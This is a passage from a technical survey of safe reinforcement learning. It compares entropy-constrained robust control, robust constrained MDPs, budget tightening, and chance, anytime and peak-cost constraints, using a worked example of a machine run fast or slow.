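Under a fixed limit on distortion, nature raises the probability to 0.027 however large the loss. If nature instead faces a fixed penalty per unit of distortion, it distorts the probability more when the loss is larger, so the second operator almost ignores small losses and pays heavily to avoid large ones.

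The operator with the fixed limit is cautious even when the stakes are tiny. If the rare event brought a small bonus instead of a small loss, its worst-case probability would drop almost to zero. QuantEcon's lecture shows this jump as a kink in the indifference curves (lines joining equally good options) where all outcomes are equal. With a fixed penalty rate instead of a fixed limit, the curves are smooth.

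*Constraint and Multiplier Preferences* (2016), a set of lecture slides, argues that the fixed limit is the more interesting of the two because its link to statistical tests gives a way to choose a plausible value. There is no natural way to choose θ without knowing the rewards, the options and the nominal model. But the constraint problem is hard to solve directly, so the slides recommend solving the multiplier problem for a trial θ, calculating how much entropy nature uses, and adjusting θ until that amount equals the limit.

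The matching Lagrange multiplier also depends on the initial state. *Disturbance Attenuation Regulator I-A* (Mannini and Rawlings, 2026) studies linear systems with a fixed limit on the sum of squared disturbances over a run. The optimal control is nonlinear in the state, and finding it involves recalculating the multiplier. *Disturbance Attenuation for Linear Systems Optimal Solutions and Nonlinear Control* (Mannini, Hespanha and Rawlings), a related paper on bounded disturbances, finds that the standard linear robust controller is optimal only for initial states in a region around zero. For large initial states, the best control approaches the ordinary regulator, which makes no allowance for disturbances, so a design that uses one multiplier for all initial states would miss this change.

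### Spending the entropy over time

An entropy limit for the whole run is not rectangular, because any entropy nature uses at one step leaves less for the others. A Bellman equation for the constraint problem therefore needs the remaining entropy as an extra state variable. If entropy is instead penalized at a fixed rate, nature can choose at each step separately, and the original state variables are enough.

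Economists have disagreed about whether such a limit makes sense over time. Larry Epstein, with Zengjing Chen and Martin Schneider, objected that it makes preferences dynamically inconsistent, because the ranking of plans could change if nature could choose again from the original set of models halfway through a run. Chen and Epstein preferred a separate limit at each date. Hansen and Sargent (2001), in *Time Inconsistency of Robust Control?*, reply that the inconsistency comes from letting nature distort the probabilities of events that have already happened, which in their example makes the problem degenerate. If nature can use only the entropy it has left, the inconsistency disappears. This is a reasonable defence, but it requires the operator to track a quantity that exists only in the analysis.

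### When a price has no matching limit

Every limit on entropy has a matching penalty weight, but the converse holds only under further conditions. Hansen and colleagues assume that it doesn't matter whether the decision-maker or nature moves first. In their setting, nature distorts external shocks, so the entropy depends only on nature's choice.

The machine does not fit that setting, because nature uses entropy only when the operator runs fast. At θ = 10, the operator always runs fast, because that scores 23.2 and running slow scores 20. But 8.8 of the 23.2 is the penalty on nature's entropy. Nature has raised the failure probability to 0.094, and the machine's return under that model is only 14.4. If nature's entropy were instead limited to the same amount, the operator would run slow and get a return of 20.

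The same mismatch occurs for every θ between 7.0 and 15.7. Above 15.7 both operators run fast, and below 7.0 both run slow. An operator who picks θ without checking the entropy it implies can therefore take risks that no entropy limit would support.

### The breakdown point

If θ is too small, the multiplier problem may have no finite value. Suppose that the loss is the square of a disturbance, which under the nominal model is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The expected loss is 1. According to the exponential formula, the worst-case loss, net of the charge for entropy, is

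(θ/2) log(θ/(θ − 2)).

This is 1.39 at θ = 4 and 3.20 at θ = 2.1, and it grows without limit as θ approaches 2. Nature raises the loss by spreading the disturbance more widely. When θ is 2 or less, the extra loss always exceeds the extra penalty, so the total has no upper limit. The breakdown point here is therefore 2, and at or below it, all the operator's policies may look equally and infinitely bad.

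QuantEcon's *Robustness* describes a control problem with the same structure. An adversary adds a disturbance w to a linear system and incurs a penalty of θw². Future loss also grows with w², so θ has to exceed the rate at which a squared disturbance creates future loss. That rate depends on the controller, and it is lower when the controller corrects disturbances quickly.

With a limit on entropy, the squared-loss example does not break down in this way, because the limit bounds how far the disturbance can spread and the corresponding multiplier is always above 2. The machine has no breakdown point above zero, because its returns are bounded. As θ falls towards zero, the value of running fast approaches what the operator would earn if the next fast step were certain to cause a failure.

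### Two limits and two prices

The two links use the same mathematics but place the limit on opposite players.

| | Constrained MDP | Robust control with an entropy limit |
|---|---|---|
| Player under the limit | The operator | Nature |
| Limited quantity | Expected discounted cost | Discounted relative entropy |
| Price | λ, which the operator pays | θ, which nature pays |
| Effect of a higher price | More caution | Less caution |
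| Price of zero | The operator ignores cost | Nature distorts freely |
| Very high price | The operator avoids all cost it can | The operator trusts the nominal model |

In a constrained MDP, the adversary chooses the multiplier λ, so fixing λ changes the game. In robust control with an entropy limit, the multiplier θ is chosen to favor the operator against nature, so fixing θ at the right value is harmless.

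Both problems are zero-sum games in which a penalty can enforce a limit, but this does not make a cost budget equivalent to an entropy limit. With an entropy penalty, the operator's best policy is to run the machine either always fast or always slow, except at the switching value of θ, about 7.0, where every mixture is equally good. So no value of θ makes the budget's 55 per cent mixture the unique best policy.

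## The view that a cost limit and robustness guard against different errors

A designer can limit both the operator's expected cost and how far the model can vary. The argument for using both is that a policy can meet its cost budget under the nominal model but exceed it in reality, because the expected cost is computed from that model. Wang, Miao and Zou (2022), in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a drone that runs out of battery and crashes because real conditions differ from those in training. Robustness alone is also not enough, because a policy that protects its reward against every model in a set may still do more harm than the designer would accept.

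### The combined problem

A robust constrained MDP evaluates both reward and cost under the worst model in an uncertainty set U:

maximise over π [ min over P in U of R(π, P) ] subject to max over P in U of C(π, P) ≤ d.

Wang and colleagues point out that a feasible policy stays within the budget under every model in U, and that the optimal policy earns at least its worst-case value under every model in U. Neither guarantee holds if the true model lies outside U. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) allows nature to choose a new model at every step based on the run's history. If the policy is stationary and the uncertainty set is rectangular, this gives nature no advantage, because some fixed model does as much damage.

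For the machine at γ_c = 0.9, always running fast meets the budget of 0.1 under the nominal model but costs 0.17 if the failure probability is 0.02, so an operator who allows for 0.02 has to run fast less often. A stationary policy that runs fast with probability q has a cost of

pq/(1 − γ_c(1 − pq)),

which stays within 0.1 as long as pq is at most 0.011. With p = 0.02, the operator can run fast at no more than 55 per cent of steps. The reward is then 28.1 if p is really 0.01 and 25.6 if it is 0.02. (The nominal budget allowed almost the same share at γ_c = 0.95, because doubling the average run has nearly the same effect on cost as doubling the failure probability.)

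The figure of 0.02 has to come from somewhere. Russel, Benosman and Van Baar (2021), in *Lyapunov Robust Constrained-MDPs*, one of the early formulations, use the amount of data. Their set contains every distribution whose L1 distance from the nominal one (the sum of the absolute differences in probability) is at most

√( (2/n) log(|S| |A| 2^|S| / α) ),

where n is the number of recorded transitions from that state and action, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and 1 − α is the confidence level. At 95 per cent confidence, 1,000 recorded fast steps with a failure rate of 0.01 would leave the operator allowing for 0.064, and 10,000 steps would leave 0.027. Getting down to 0.02 takes about 29,000 steps. The rule is this cautious because it works for any distribution and makes no use of the fact that failures are rare.

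### Which part to make robust

In *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues (2020) distinguish two objectives. R3C (robust return, robust constraint) is the problem above. RC (robust constraint) evaluates the cost under the worst model but the reward under the nominal model. They recommend RC when changes in the environment are likely to affect the constraint much more than the return.

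For the machine with a maximum failure probability of 0.02, both give the same policy. They give different policies when the maximum exceeds 1/19, where running fast stops being worthwhile in the worst case. At a maximum of 0.06, the two stationary policies are as follows.

| Objective | Share of fast steps | Reward if p = 0.01 | Reward if p = 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RC | 18% | 22.9 | 19.6 |
| R3C | 0% | 20.0 | 20.0 |

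Both policies keep the cost within 0.1 under every model in the set. R3C earns 2.9 less reward than RC under the nominal model and 0.4 more under the worst one. An operator who wants robustness only to prevent harm has little reason to accept that trade, so RC seems the better choice here.

### Worst models that cannot both be real

R3C evaluates a policy's reward under the model that minimises it and its cost under the model that maximises it. For the machine, these are the same model, because a failure both incurs the cost and ends the reward. But they can differ. Suppose the budget instead covers pollution, each fast step emits 0.01 units, and the failure probability lies between 0 and 0.02. Reward is then lowest at 0.02, because the machine breaks soonest, while pollution is highest at 0, because the machine never breaks and keeps polluting. The policy therefore seems to guard against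 two models that cannot both be true.

This is less of a defect than it appears. Requiring the lowest reward to be at least z and the highest cost to be at most d is the same as requiring every model to meet both limits. Any of the models could be the true one, and the two worst cases are only a convenient way to check them all.

The objection does apply when a fixed price combines reward and cost. With a pollution budget of 0.09 and a price of 100, always running fast scores 39.0 if the failure probability is 0 and 29.5 if it is 0.02. Adding the separate worst cases for reward and cost gives 28.0, which no model in the set produces. Bossens (2023), in *Robust Lagrangian and Adversarial Policy Gradient for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, avoids this by looking for the single model that minimises reward minus priced cost. In the example, that model has a failure probability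 of 0.02, and always running fast meets the budget there by polluting 0.085. But the same policy pollutes 0.1 if the machine never fails, and the combined worst case at this price misses that violation. If nature can raise the price without limit after seeing the policy, as in the original price game, the combined and separate worst cases give the same result.

The conflict also makes the problem harder to solve. *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (2024) proves that a method that follows the sum of the objective and constraint gradients can get stuck at a poor policy when the two gradients point in opposite directions. Its algorithm, the first with a guarantee of near-optimality, follows only one gradient at a time and finds the best attainable objective by bisection. Ganguly, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Policy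 Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees*, avoid the bisection. They write the objective as a quantity to minimise, then reduce whichever is larger, the scaled objective or the worst constraint violation. Their method reaches a feasible policy within ε of the best in a number of iterations proportional to 1/ε², provided the designer knows the margin by which the best policy satisfies the constraint. These two methods, like the one in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025), don't rely on strong duality, which can fail in these problems.

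### An error that no budget reveals

The clearest reason to treat the two protections as separate is that a nominal budget, however small, cannot protect against some errors in the nominal model. Suppose a slow machine never fails under the nominal model but actually fails with probability 0.002 per step. Always running slow then has a nominal cost of zero at every constraint discount factor, but its real cost is 0.020 at γ_c = 0.9 and 0.17 at γ_c = 0.99. Lowering the budget does not help, because even a budget of zero allows the operator to run slow forever. The constrained problem depends only on the nominal model, the reward, the cost, the budget and the discount factors, none of which changes with the true failure probability.

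The difference shows up in the policy if the operator has a third action, pausing the machine for a step, which earns nothing and carries no risk. Under the nominal model, running slow is as safe as pausing and earns more, so the operator never pauses, whatever the budget, discount factor or weight on the constraint. Suppose instead that the operator allows for a failure probability of up to 0.002 when running slow, and has a budget of 0.01 at γ_c = 0.9. The best stationary policy is then to run slow at about half of the steps and pause at the rest. Because this policy pauses, no nominal constrained problem with the same rewards and costs would select it.

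An uncertainty set reveals the error only if it contains the true model. Ganguly and colleagues list three popular ways to measure distance from the nominal model: total variation, χ² and relative entropy. Total variation is the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other, or half the L1 distance. A total variation set includes the slow failure if the set's radius is at least 0.002. Sets based on χ² or relative entropy exclude it at any radius, because both measures are infinite for a model that allows an outcome the nominal model rules out.

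Including such errors can also make the problem infeasible. At γ_c = 0.9 and a budget of 0.1, an operator without a pause action cannot satisfy the constraint if the uncertainty set includes a slow failure probability above 0.011. Under the data rule of Russel and colleagues, the set still includes 0.017 after 10,000 slow steps without a failure. The operator would need about 24,000 such steps before even slow running satisfied the robust constraint.

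### Tightening the budget instead

A simpler remedy is to keep the nominal model and lower the budget to leave a margin for error. *Explicit Explore, Exploit, or Escape* (2021) contains a lemma of this kind. In the part of the environment that the learner already knows well, a policy whose simulated cost is at most d − 2ε has a real cost of at most d.

In the machine example, running fast at 55 per cent of steps has a nominal cost of 0.052 at γ_c = 0.9. Cutting the nominal budget from 0.1 to 0.052 therefore gives the same stationary policy as the robust constraint with p up to 0.02. But the operator has to solve the robust problem to find 0.052. To choose a margin without solving it, they need a general bound on how much a model error can change the cost.

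Suppose that each step costs between 0 and 1, and that at every state the true distribution of the next state differs from the nominal one by at most δ in total variation. Fix a policy, and let D be the largest difference, over all states, between its expected discounted cost under the two models. The difference at any state has two parts. One comes from the error in the next transition. Future costs lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ_c), so moving a share δ of the probability changes their expectation by at most δ/(1 − γ_c). The other part comes from errors later on, which amount to at most D from the next state. Both lie one step ahead, so

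D ≤ γ_c δ/(1 − γ_c) + γ_c D, which gives D ≤ γ_c δ/(1 − γ_c)².

For δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.9 at γ_c = 0.9, where the largest possible cost is 10. At γ_c = 0.99, the bound is 99 and the largest possible cost is 100, so the bound is almost uninformative.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that part of this growth comes from the method of proof. The recursion allows a fresh share δ of the whole probability to go astray at every step, even though some of it has gone astray already. They instead track the overlap between the two distributions over states, which is at least (1 − δ)^t after t steps. With known costs, this gives

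D ≤ 1/(1 − γ_c) − 1/(1 − γ_c(1 − δ)),

or 0.83 at γ_c = 0.9 and 49.7 at γ_c = 0.99. The error thus acts like a shorter horizon, with γ_c(1 − δ) in place of γ_c. No better general bound exists. If a state costs 1 per step for ever under one model, and under the other leaks with probability δ per step into a state that costs nothing, the difference is exactly this large. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) draws the conclusion that further gains must come from how designers train their simulators, not from sharper analysis.

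Both bounds exceed the machine's budget of 0.1. A bound specific to this machine is smaller because the machine can fail only once. Moving probability δ from survival to failure adds at most δ to the cost of each step, so the total increase is at most δ/(1 − γ_c), which is 0.1 for δ = 0.01. The true shift for always running fast is 0.078. Subtracting a margin of 0.1 leaves a budget of zero, so the operator runs slow and earns 20, although the robust constraint would have allowed 28.1 under the nominal model. No cut to the budget protects against the slow failure, because always running slow fits even a budget of zero.

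### A surcharge where the model is doubtful

A uniform cut reduces every risky action alike, including those the designer understands well. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) instead adds a penalty to the cost of each state and action. It builds on domain randomisation, a common method in robotics that trains one policy across many simulators with different physical parameters. If the constraint applies only to the average cost over simulators, that average can understate the real cost. For example, if half the simulators give the fast machine a failure probability of 0 and half give it 0.02, always running fast has an average cost of 0.085 at γ_c = 0.9. This is within the budget, but the real cost is 0.17 if the second half are right.

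The real cost is provably at most the average simulated cost plus a term for the gap between simulated and real transitions, weighted by how often the policy visits each state and action. A designer cannot measure that gap without real data, but can instead compare several simulators' predictions of the next state and penalize disagreement between them.

For the machine, a surcharge of 0.01 on each fast step covers any true failure probability up to 0.02. The nominal problem with that surcharge allows fast running at 52 per cent of steps, which is close to the 55 per cent allowed by the robust constraint and far better than the uniform cut. As and colleagues acknowledge that any surcharge shrinks the set of feasible policies, and may keep the policy away from regions that are safe in reality but uncertain in simulation. The method also depends on the simulators differing where their predictions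 could be wrong. If slow running never fails in any of them, their predictions for it are the same and the surcharge is zero.

Real data can reduce the margin. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) bounds the deployed cost by the budget plus a term proportional to the error in the estimated parameters of the real system. That term shrinks to zero as the estimate becomes exact.

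More simulation does not have this effect. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (Lim and Yoo, 2026) tightens the constraint to allow for two errors in estimating a policy's cost from many short simulated runs. One is chance variation in a finite sample, and the other arises because earlier versions of the policy influenced the states where the runs begin. If the second allowance is large enough and the estimated cost plus both allowances is within the budget, the policy's expected cost in the simulator is also within the budget, with at least the probability the designer chose. Applied to 1,000 complete runs of the machine at full speed, the paper's formula for chance variation gives a margin of about 0.026 at 95 per cent confidence, which is large enough for the operator to reject the policy. With 100,000 runs, the margin falls to 0.002 and the operator accepts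 it. But if the simulator uses 0.01 and the true value is 0.02, the real cost is still 0.17.

### How much uncertainty a budget can bear

*Transition Uncertainties in Constrained Markov Decision Models* (Varagapriya, 2025) solves the robust constrained problem for a factory machine with seven states, five of increasing age and two for minor and major repairs. At each step the owner decides whether to repair the machine, aiming to minimise the expected working cost while keeping the opportunity cost, from poor output or lost production, below a limit. A parameter σ sets the size of the uncertainty set. Most transition probabilities p̄ can rise by up to σ(1 − p̄) or fall by up to σp̄, so the set includes transitions that have never been observed.

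| σ | Worst-case working cost | Chance of repair, newest state | Chance of repair, second state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.0 | 0.76 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 92.7 | 0.71 | 0 |
| 0.03 | 107.9 | 0 | 0.83 |
| 0.05 | 122.5 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 0.07 | 137.5 | 0 | 0.51 |
| 0.1 | 157.8 to 160.0 | 0 | 0.22 |
| 0.3 | No feasible policy | – | – |

Even at σ = 0, the set includes some uncertainty about a machine that has just had a minor repair. The table lists worst-case costs, which would rise with σ even if the policy stayed the same, so they do not show what the owner gives up when the observed probabilities are right. With more uncertainty, the policy changes so that the owner repairs young machines less often, probably because repairing them has a higher opportunity cost than leaving them alone and the worst case leaves less room under the limit. The owner repairs machines in the four worst states at every feasible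 setting.

Feasibility depends on the shape of the set as well as its size. When Varagapriya also limits the combined length of the deviations at each state to 0.01, the problem with σ = 0.3 becomes feasible again, at a cost between 84.7 and 90.4. The cost is given as a range because the problem is no longer a linear program and is harder to solve. With 25 states and a limit of two hours, the solver usually left a wide gap between its lower and upper bounds. These results cover only stationary policies, and an earlier example shows that a policy that changes over time can do better in the robust problem.

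A policy can exceed its budget even when every transition probability is right. In the earlier example at γ_c = 0.95, always running fast met the budget only because half of the runs began with a broken machine. If only a tenth do, the average cost rises to 0.151, which is over the budget, even though the transition probabilities are the same.

Tercan and Ozay measured this effect on a simulated pendulum that hangs partly in water. The controller has to balance it upright within separate limits on time under water and energy use. They computed the best policy for each of three starting distributions, then estimated the share of 100 random starting distributions for which each policy met both limits and came within 0.01 of the best possible return.

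The policy designed for starts near the top succeeded in 26 per cent of cases, the one for starts at the bottom in 1 per cent, and the one for uniform starts in 51 per cent. The policy for the top usually failed by using too much energy. Balancing a pendulum that is already upright takes little force, so that policy could waste energy in states it rarely reached and still stay within budget. The policy for the bottom met the budgets from a wider range of starts, but it used force so sparingly that its return was slightly too low to count as a success.

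When the starting distribution is the only uncertainty, a policy that takes the starting state as an input can be optimal for every possible start. Finding this policy requires solving a separate constrained problem for each starting state, and the discretised pendulum has 2,500 starting states.

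## The view that every single run must be safe

A robust constrained MDP enforces its budget despite errors in the model, but only on average over runs. Control engineers often use a stricter standard, which requires the system to stay inside a safe set of states at every step of every run. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) applies this standard to learning. It argues that the usual constrained methods give no formal guarantee, so catastrophic failures can still occur after deployment.

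In one run of 100 steps, a machine wears a little at every step, at a cost of 0.01 each time. In another, nothing happens for 99 steps and then the machine breaks down, at a cost of 1. Both runs have a total cost of 1, so a limit on total cost treats them alike. Discounting can even make the breakdown look better. At γ_c = 0.95, the discounted cost is 0.199 for the wear and 0.006 for the breakdown. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) therefore limits the peak cost, which is the largest single cost along a run. The peak cost is 0.01 for the first run and 1 for the second.

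Averaging over runs also hides disasters. If one run in ten ends in a breakdown, the expected cost is the same as if every run had a cost of 0.1. Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021) add in *Feasible Actor-Critic* that an average over starting states lets a policy be unsafe from some of them, as happened with the half-broken machines in the first section. An average is no use for some resources. McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a car, which cannot run on expected fuel.

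### What each constraint limits

A joint chance constraint limits the probability that a run ever enters an unsafe state. Another kind limits the probability that a run's total cost exceeds a budget. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) uses the second kind, with discounted costs, and lets the policy depend on the run so far.

An almost-sure budget requires the total cost to stay within the budget with probability one. An anytime constraint, which McMahan and Zhu introduced, applies the same requirement to the running total at every step. The two differ only if some costs are negative. For example, a car with a 40-litre tank might need 50 litres to reach the first filling station and take on 20 there, which counts as a negative cost. The final total of 30 litres is within a budget of 40, but the car would run out of fuel before reaching the station.

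Per-step limits apply either to the expected cost at each step or to the actual cost at each step of every run. If the limit on actual cost is the same at every step, it limits each run's peak cost.

The table applies these constraints to two machines, without discounting. One always incurs wear of 0.01 at each fast step. The other is the machine used so far, which fails with probability 0.01 at a cost of 1. All limits are 0.1, and the operator does not randomise.

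| Constraint | Requirement | Fast steps allowed, certain wear | Fast steps allowed, random failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost | E[Σ c_t] ≤ 0.1 | 10 | 10 |
| Expected cost per step | E[c_t] ≤ 0.1 at every step | No limit | No limit |
| Joint chance constraint | P(machine ever fails) ≤ 0.1 | No limit | 10 |
| Chance constraint on total cost | P(Σ c_t > 0.1) ≤ 0.1 | 10 | 10 |
| Almost-sure or anytime budget | Σ c_t ≤ 0.1 on every run | 10 | 0 |
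| Peak cost | c_t ≤ 0.1 at every step of every run | No limit | 0 |

The limits on expected cost do not distinguish between the two machines. A peak limit does, but it does not account for accumulation, so it would let the operator wear out the first machine. The weakest constraint for the second machine is a fixed limit on expected cost per step, which lets the operator run it fast forever and so makes eventual failure certain.

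### How the constraints relate

Wachi and colleagues prove that per-step limits can express a budget for the whole run. Let η_t be the budget that remains at step t. It starts at η_0 = d and changes by

η_{t+1} = (η_t − c_t)/γ_c.

Because costs are never negative, the discounted total stays within d exactly when c_t ≤ η_t at every step. An almost-sure budget is therefore an almost-sure per-step limit that varies over time, and the same equivalence holds in expectation. Dividing by γ_c makes an unused budget grow, which affects how cautious the policy is.

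Wachi and colleagues consider the per-step forms promising because they are easier to handle, and algorithms for per-step limits on actual cost typically guarantee safety both during and after training. But η_t depends on the cost the run has already accumulated, so a designer cannot set these limits in advance, and the learner has to include the remaining budget in the state.

They also show how an expected cost can bound the probability of disaster. By Boole's inequality, the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. Hence

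P(unsafe at some step) ≤ Σ P(unsafe at step t) = E[number of unsafe steps].

Any policy that keeps the expected number of unsafe steps at or below 0.1 has at most a 10 per cent chance of ever being unsafe. The number of unsafe steps is a sum of costs, so standard methods for constrained MDPs can be used to limit its expected value.

The bound is conservative because a run with several unsafe steps counts several times in the sum but only once in the probability. If the operator runs the machine fast for 10 steps, it fails with probability 0.096. If a failed machine stays in an unsafe state, the expected number of unsafe steps is 0.53, so limiting that number to 0.1 would rule out a policy that the joint chance constraint allows. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues, 2023) notes that such bounds are especially conservative over long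 horizons.

Counting only the first violation removes the gap. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) adds a marker to the state. The marker equals 1 at the first unsafe step and 0 at all others, so its expected sum is exactly the probability of ever being unsafe. The machine's cost already counts only the first violation, because a failure ends the run.

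The argument requires γ_c = 1. With discounting, later violations count for less, and the sum can fall below the probability it should bound. This is why always running fast could meet the budget at γ_c = 0.9 even though it was certain to fail eventually.

### States from which safety is still possible

A safety violation can become unavoidable before it happens. Ma and colleagues use emergency braking as an example. A car that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs v²/10 metres to stop from a speed of v metres per second, so it needs 40 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. If it is 30 metres from an obstacle at that speed, no policy can prevent the collision.

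Reachability analysis identifies the states from which some policy can stay safe. One method starts with the safe set and removes every state in which each available action has some chance of leading outside the set. It repeats this with the smaller set until it can remove no more states. In each remaining state, some action is certain to keep the system within the remaining set, which control theorists call control-invariant.

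This calculation depends on which transitions are possible, not on how likely they are. The resulting set is the same whether the probability of failure is one in a hundred or one in a billion. Requiring every run to be safe is therefore the same as requiring safety under the worst model that has the same possible transitions as the nominal one. In this respect, an almost-sure constraint is much closer to robust control than a limit on expected cost. The almost-sure constraint doesn't need accurate estimates of nonzero probabilities, but it gives no protection if the nominal model wrongly rules out an outcome, as with the slow failure in the previous section.

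Yun and colleagues point out that finding and verifying control-invariant sets scales poorly with the number of state variables, and often makes the policy too conservative. To avoid computing the whole set, they start from a small region where a simple controller provably keeps the system safe, and train a backup policy to return there quickly. A state counts as recoverable if a simulation of the backup policy reaches the region in time without leaving the safe set. The main policy then learns to maximise reward, while a final layer replaces each proposed action with the nearest one that keeps the system in a recoverable state.

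In simulations of a vehicle keeping its lane and a quadrotor with a 10-dimensional state, the method was safe in every run and performed better than all the alternatives tested. Its guarantee assumes that the dynamics are deterministic and known, so it doesn't cover the errors that robust control addresses.

Ma and colleagues give each starting state its own constraint and its own Lagrange multiplier, which a neural network learns. If no policy can satisfy the constraint from a given state, the multiplier keeps growing, which identifies that state as infeasible. Each constraint still limits an expected discounted cost, so the method still averages over runs from the same starting state, though it no longer averages over starting states.

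In the paper's experiments, the method led to fewer violations and higher rewards than earlier methods. The higher rewards probably come from better training. If every starting state is feasible, any policy that satisfies all the separate constraints also satisfies the averaged one, so the best reward under the separate constraints cannot exceed the best reward under the averaged one.

### The peak-cost recursion

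Peak cost does not add up over time, so the usual Bellman equation for costs does not apply. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues use a different recursion. For a fixed policy and a cost c(s) that depends on the state,

V(s) = (1 − γ) c(s) + γ max( c(s), E[V(s′)] ),

where s′ is the next state.

At γ = 0, this is c(s), the present cost. As γ approaches 1, it approaches the larger of the present cost and the expected value of the next state. If the system is deterministic, that is the highest cost from the present state onward.

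Between these extremes, γ controls how strongly later costs affect the current value. Suppose a disaster with a cost of 1 lies k steps ahead and all other costs are zero. The value is 1 when the disaster occurs, γ one step earlier and γ² two steps earlier, so it is γ^k now. At k = 10, the value is 0.001 for γ = 0.5, 0.35 for γ = 0.9 and 0.90 for γ = 0.99.

The run with constant wear has a value of 0.01 at any γ. The run with a breakdown at the last step has an initial value of γ^99. At γ = 0.95 this is 0.006, so the recursion still ranks the breakdown as the smaller danger. It ranks the two runs correctly only if γ is above about 0.955. The advantage of setting γ below 1 is that repeatedly applying the recursion then converges to the right answer, though γ = 1 also works for runs of fixed length.

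When transitions are random, the expectation inside the recursion changes what the recursion computes. Suppose the present cost is 0.5 and the final cost, one step later, is 1 or 0 with equal probability. At γ = 1 the recursion gives max(0.5, 0.5) = 0.5. But the peak is 1 on half the runs and 0.5 on the other half, so the recursion understates both the average peak, 0.75, and the worst case, 1.

For the machine, let the failed state have a cost of 1 and the working state a cost of 0. Always running fast then has the value

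V = γ(0.01 + 0.99V), which gives V = 0.01γ/(1 − 0.99γ).

This is γ times the expected discounted cost from the first section. At γ = 0.9 it is 0.083, so a peak-cost limit of 0.1 would let the operator run fast forever, even though the true peak of a run that fails is 1. For a single all-or-nothing failure, this version of the peak-cost constraint is equivalent to the constraint it was meant to replace.

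Mukhopadhyay and colleagues state that the recursion matches the true peak constraint in the deterministic case. They also evaluate it under the worst model in an uncertainty set. If the failure probability can be as high as 0.02, the value at γ = 0.9 rises to 0.15, which exceeds the limit but is still an average under that model. Taking the largest V over all possible next states, instead of the expectation, would give a true worst case. The value of running fast would then be γ for any failure probability above zero. (Even in its original form the constraint is no longer linear in the occupancy measure, so pricing it can leave a duality gap.)

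### What strictness costs

Stricter constraints usually lower the reward, as Wachi and colleagues point out. The machine operator earns 20 if no run may fail, compared with 28.1 under a budget of 0.1 at γ_c = 0.95. Constraints on every run also require the policy to remember past costs. Suppose the budget is 1, the first step costs 0 or 1 at random, and the second step offers a large reward at a cost of 1. An operator who remembers the first cost can take the reward whenever that cost was 0, but without that memory, the operator must always refuse it. McMahan and Zhu prove that policies without this memory can be arbitrarily worse, even with one state, two actions and two steps.

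Problems with anytime constraints are also computationally hard, because they include the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable set of items that fits in a bag. At step i the decision-maker takes or leaves item i. The item's value is the reward, its weight is the cost, and the bag's capacity is the budget. McMahan and Zhu use this mapping to prove that the anytime-constrained problem is NP-complete even with one state, two actions and known whole-number costs. With two anytime constraints, even finding a feasible policy is NP-hard.

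Adding the running total to the state, and removing any action that could exceed the budget, turns the problem into an ordinary MDP. The best policy then needs no randomisation, unlike the best policy under an expected budget. But the number of possible totals can double at every step, and this exact method took about a minute in tests with only 15 steps.

Rounding the totals down to multiples of a small unit keeps the number of distinct totals manageable. The resulting policy earns at least the optimal reward and exceeds the budget by at most a chosen margin. The calculation takes polynomial time as long as no single cost is too large relative to the budget or the size of the problem. With a margin of 10 per cent, McMahan and Zhu solved problems with 100 steps in about two seconds. Lowering the budget in advance by the same margin ensures that no run exceeds the original budget, although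 the reward may be much lower. In their tests, the two versions earned nearly the same reward.

If there is only one constraint, rounding need not affect the budget. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) reverses the problem by requiring a certain reward and minimising the cost, so rounding affects the reward and leaves the cost exact. The method finds deterministic policies that satisfy an anytime, almost-sure or expected-cost constraint and come as close as desired to the best reward for such policies.

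### Why chance constraints are harder

The same method fails for a chance constraint on total cost. Finding even one feasible policy is NP-hard, so unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always return a feasible, nearly optimal policy. A planner has to track the cost so far in each run, as with an anytime constraint. It also has to divide a shared allowance of failures among the runs, much as it would divide cost under an expected budget.

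*Probabilistic Goal Markov Decision Processes* (Xu and Mannor, 2011) gives a pseudo-polynomial algorithm, whose running time can grow with the size of the numbers in the problem and not just with how many digits they have. *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) provides the first polynomial-time approximation. It allows small excesses in both the budget and the probability of exceeding it, so chance constraints are intractable only if they must be satisfied exactly.

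*A Fully Polynomial Time Approximation Scheme for Constrained MDPs* (2022) describes a cruder approach, which replaces the chance constraint with an expected-cost constraint. By Markov's inequality, the probability that a non-negative total cost exceeds d is at most its expectation divided by d. Keeping the expected total below 0.5 therefore keeps the probability of exceeding a budget of 10 below 5 per cent. But this rules out a policy whose total cost is exactly 1 on every run, well within the budget.

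The hardness comes from adding up costs. If the constraint concerns only whether a run ever enters an unsafe state, Schmid and colleagues show that the state needs one extra yes-or-no variable, which records whether the run has been safe so far. The probability of staying safe is the expected final value of this variable, so the chance constraint becomes an ordinary limit on an expectation. An optimal policy chooses at random between two deterministic policies before the run starts and follows that choice throughout. *Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming* (Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues, 2024) solves the problem over a finite horizon with a linear program.

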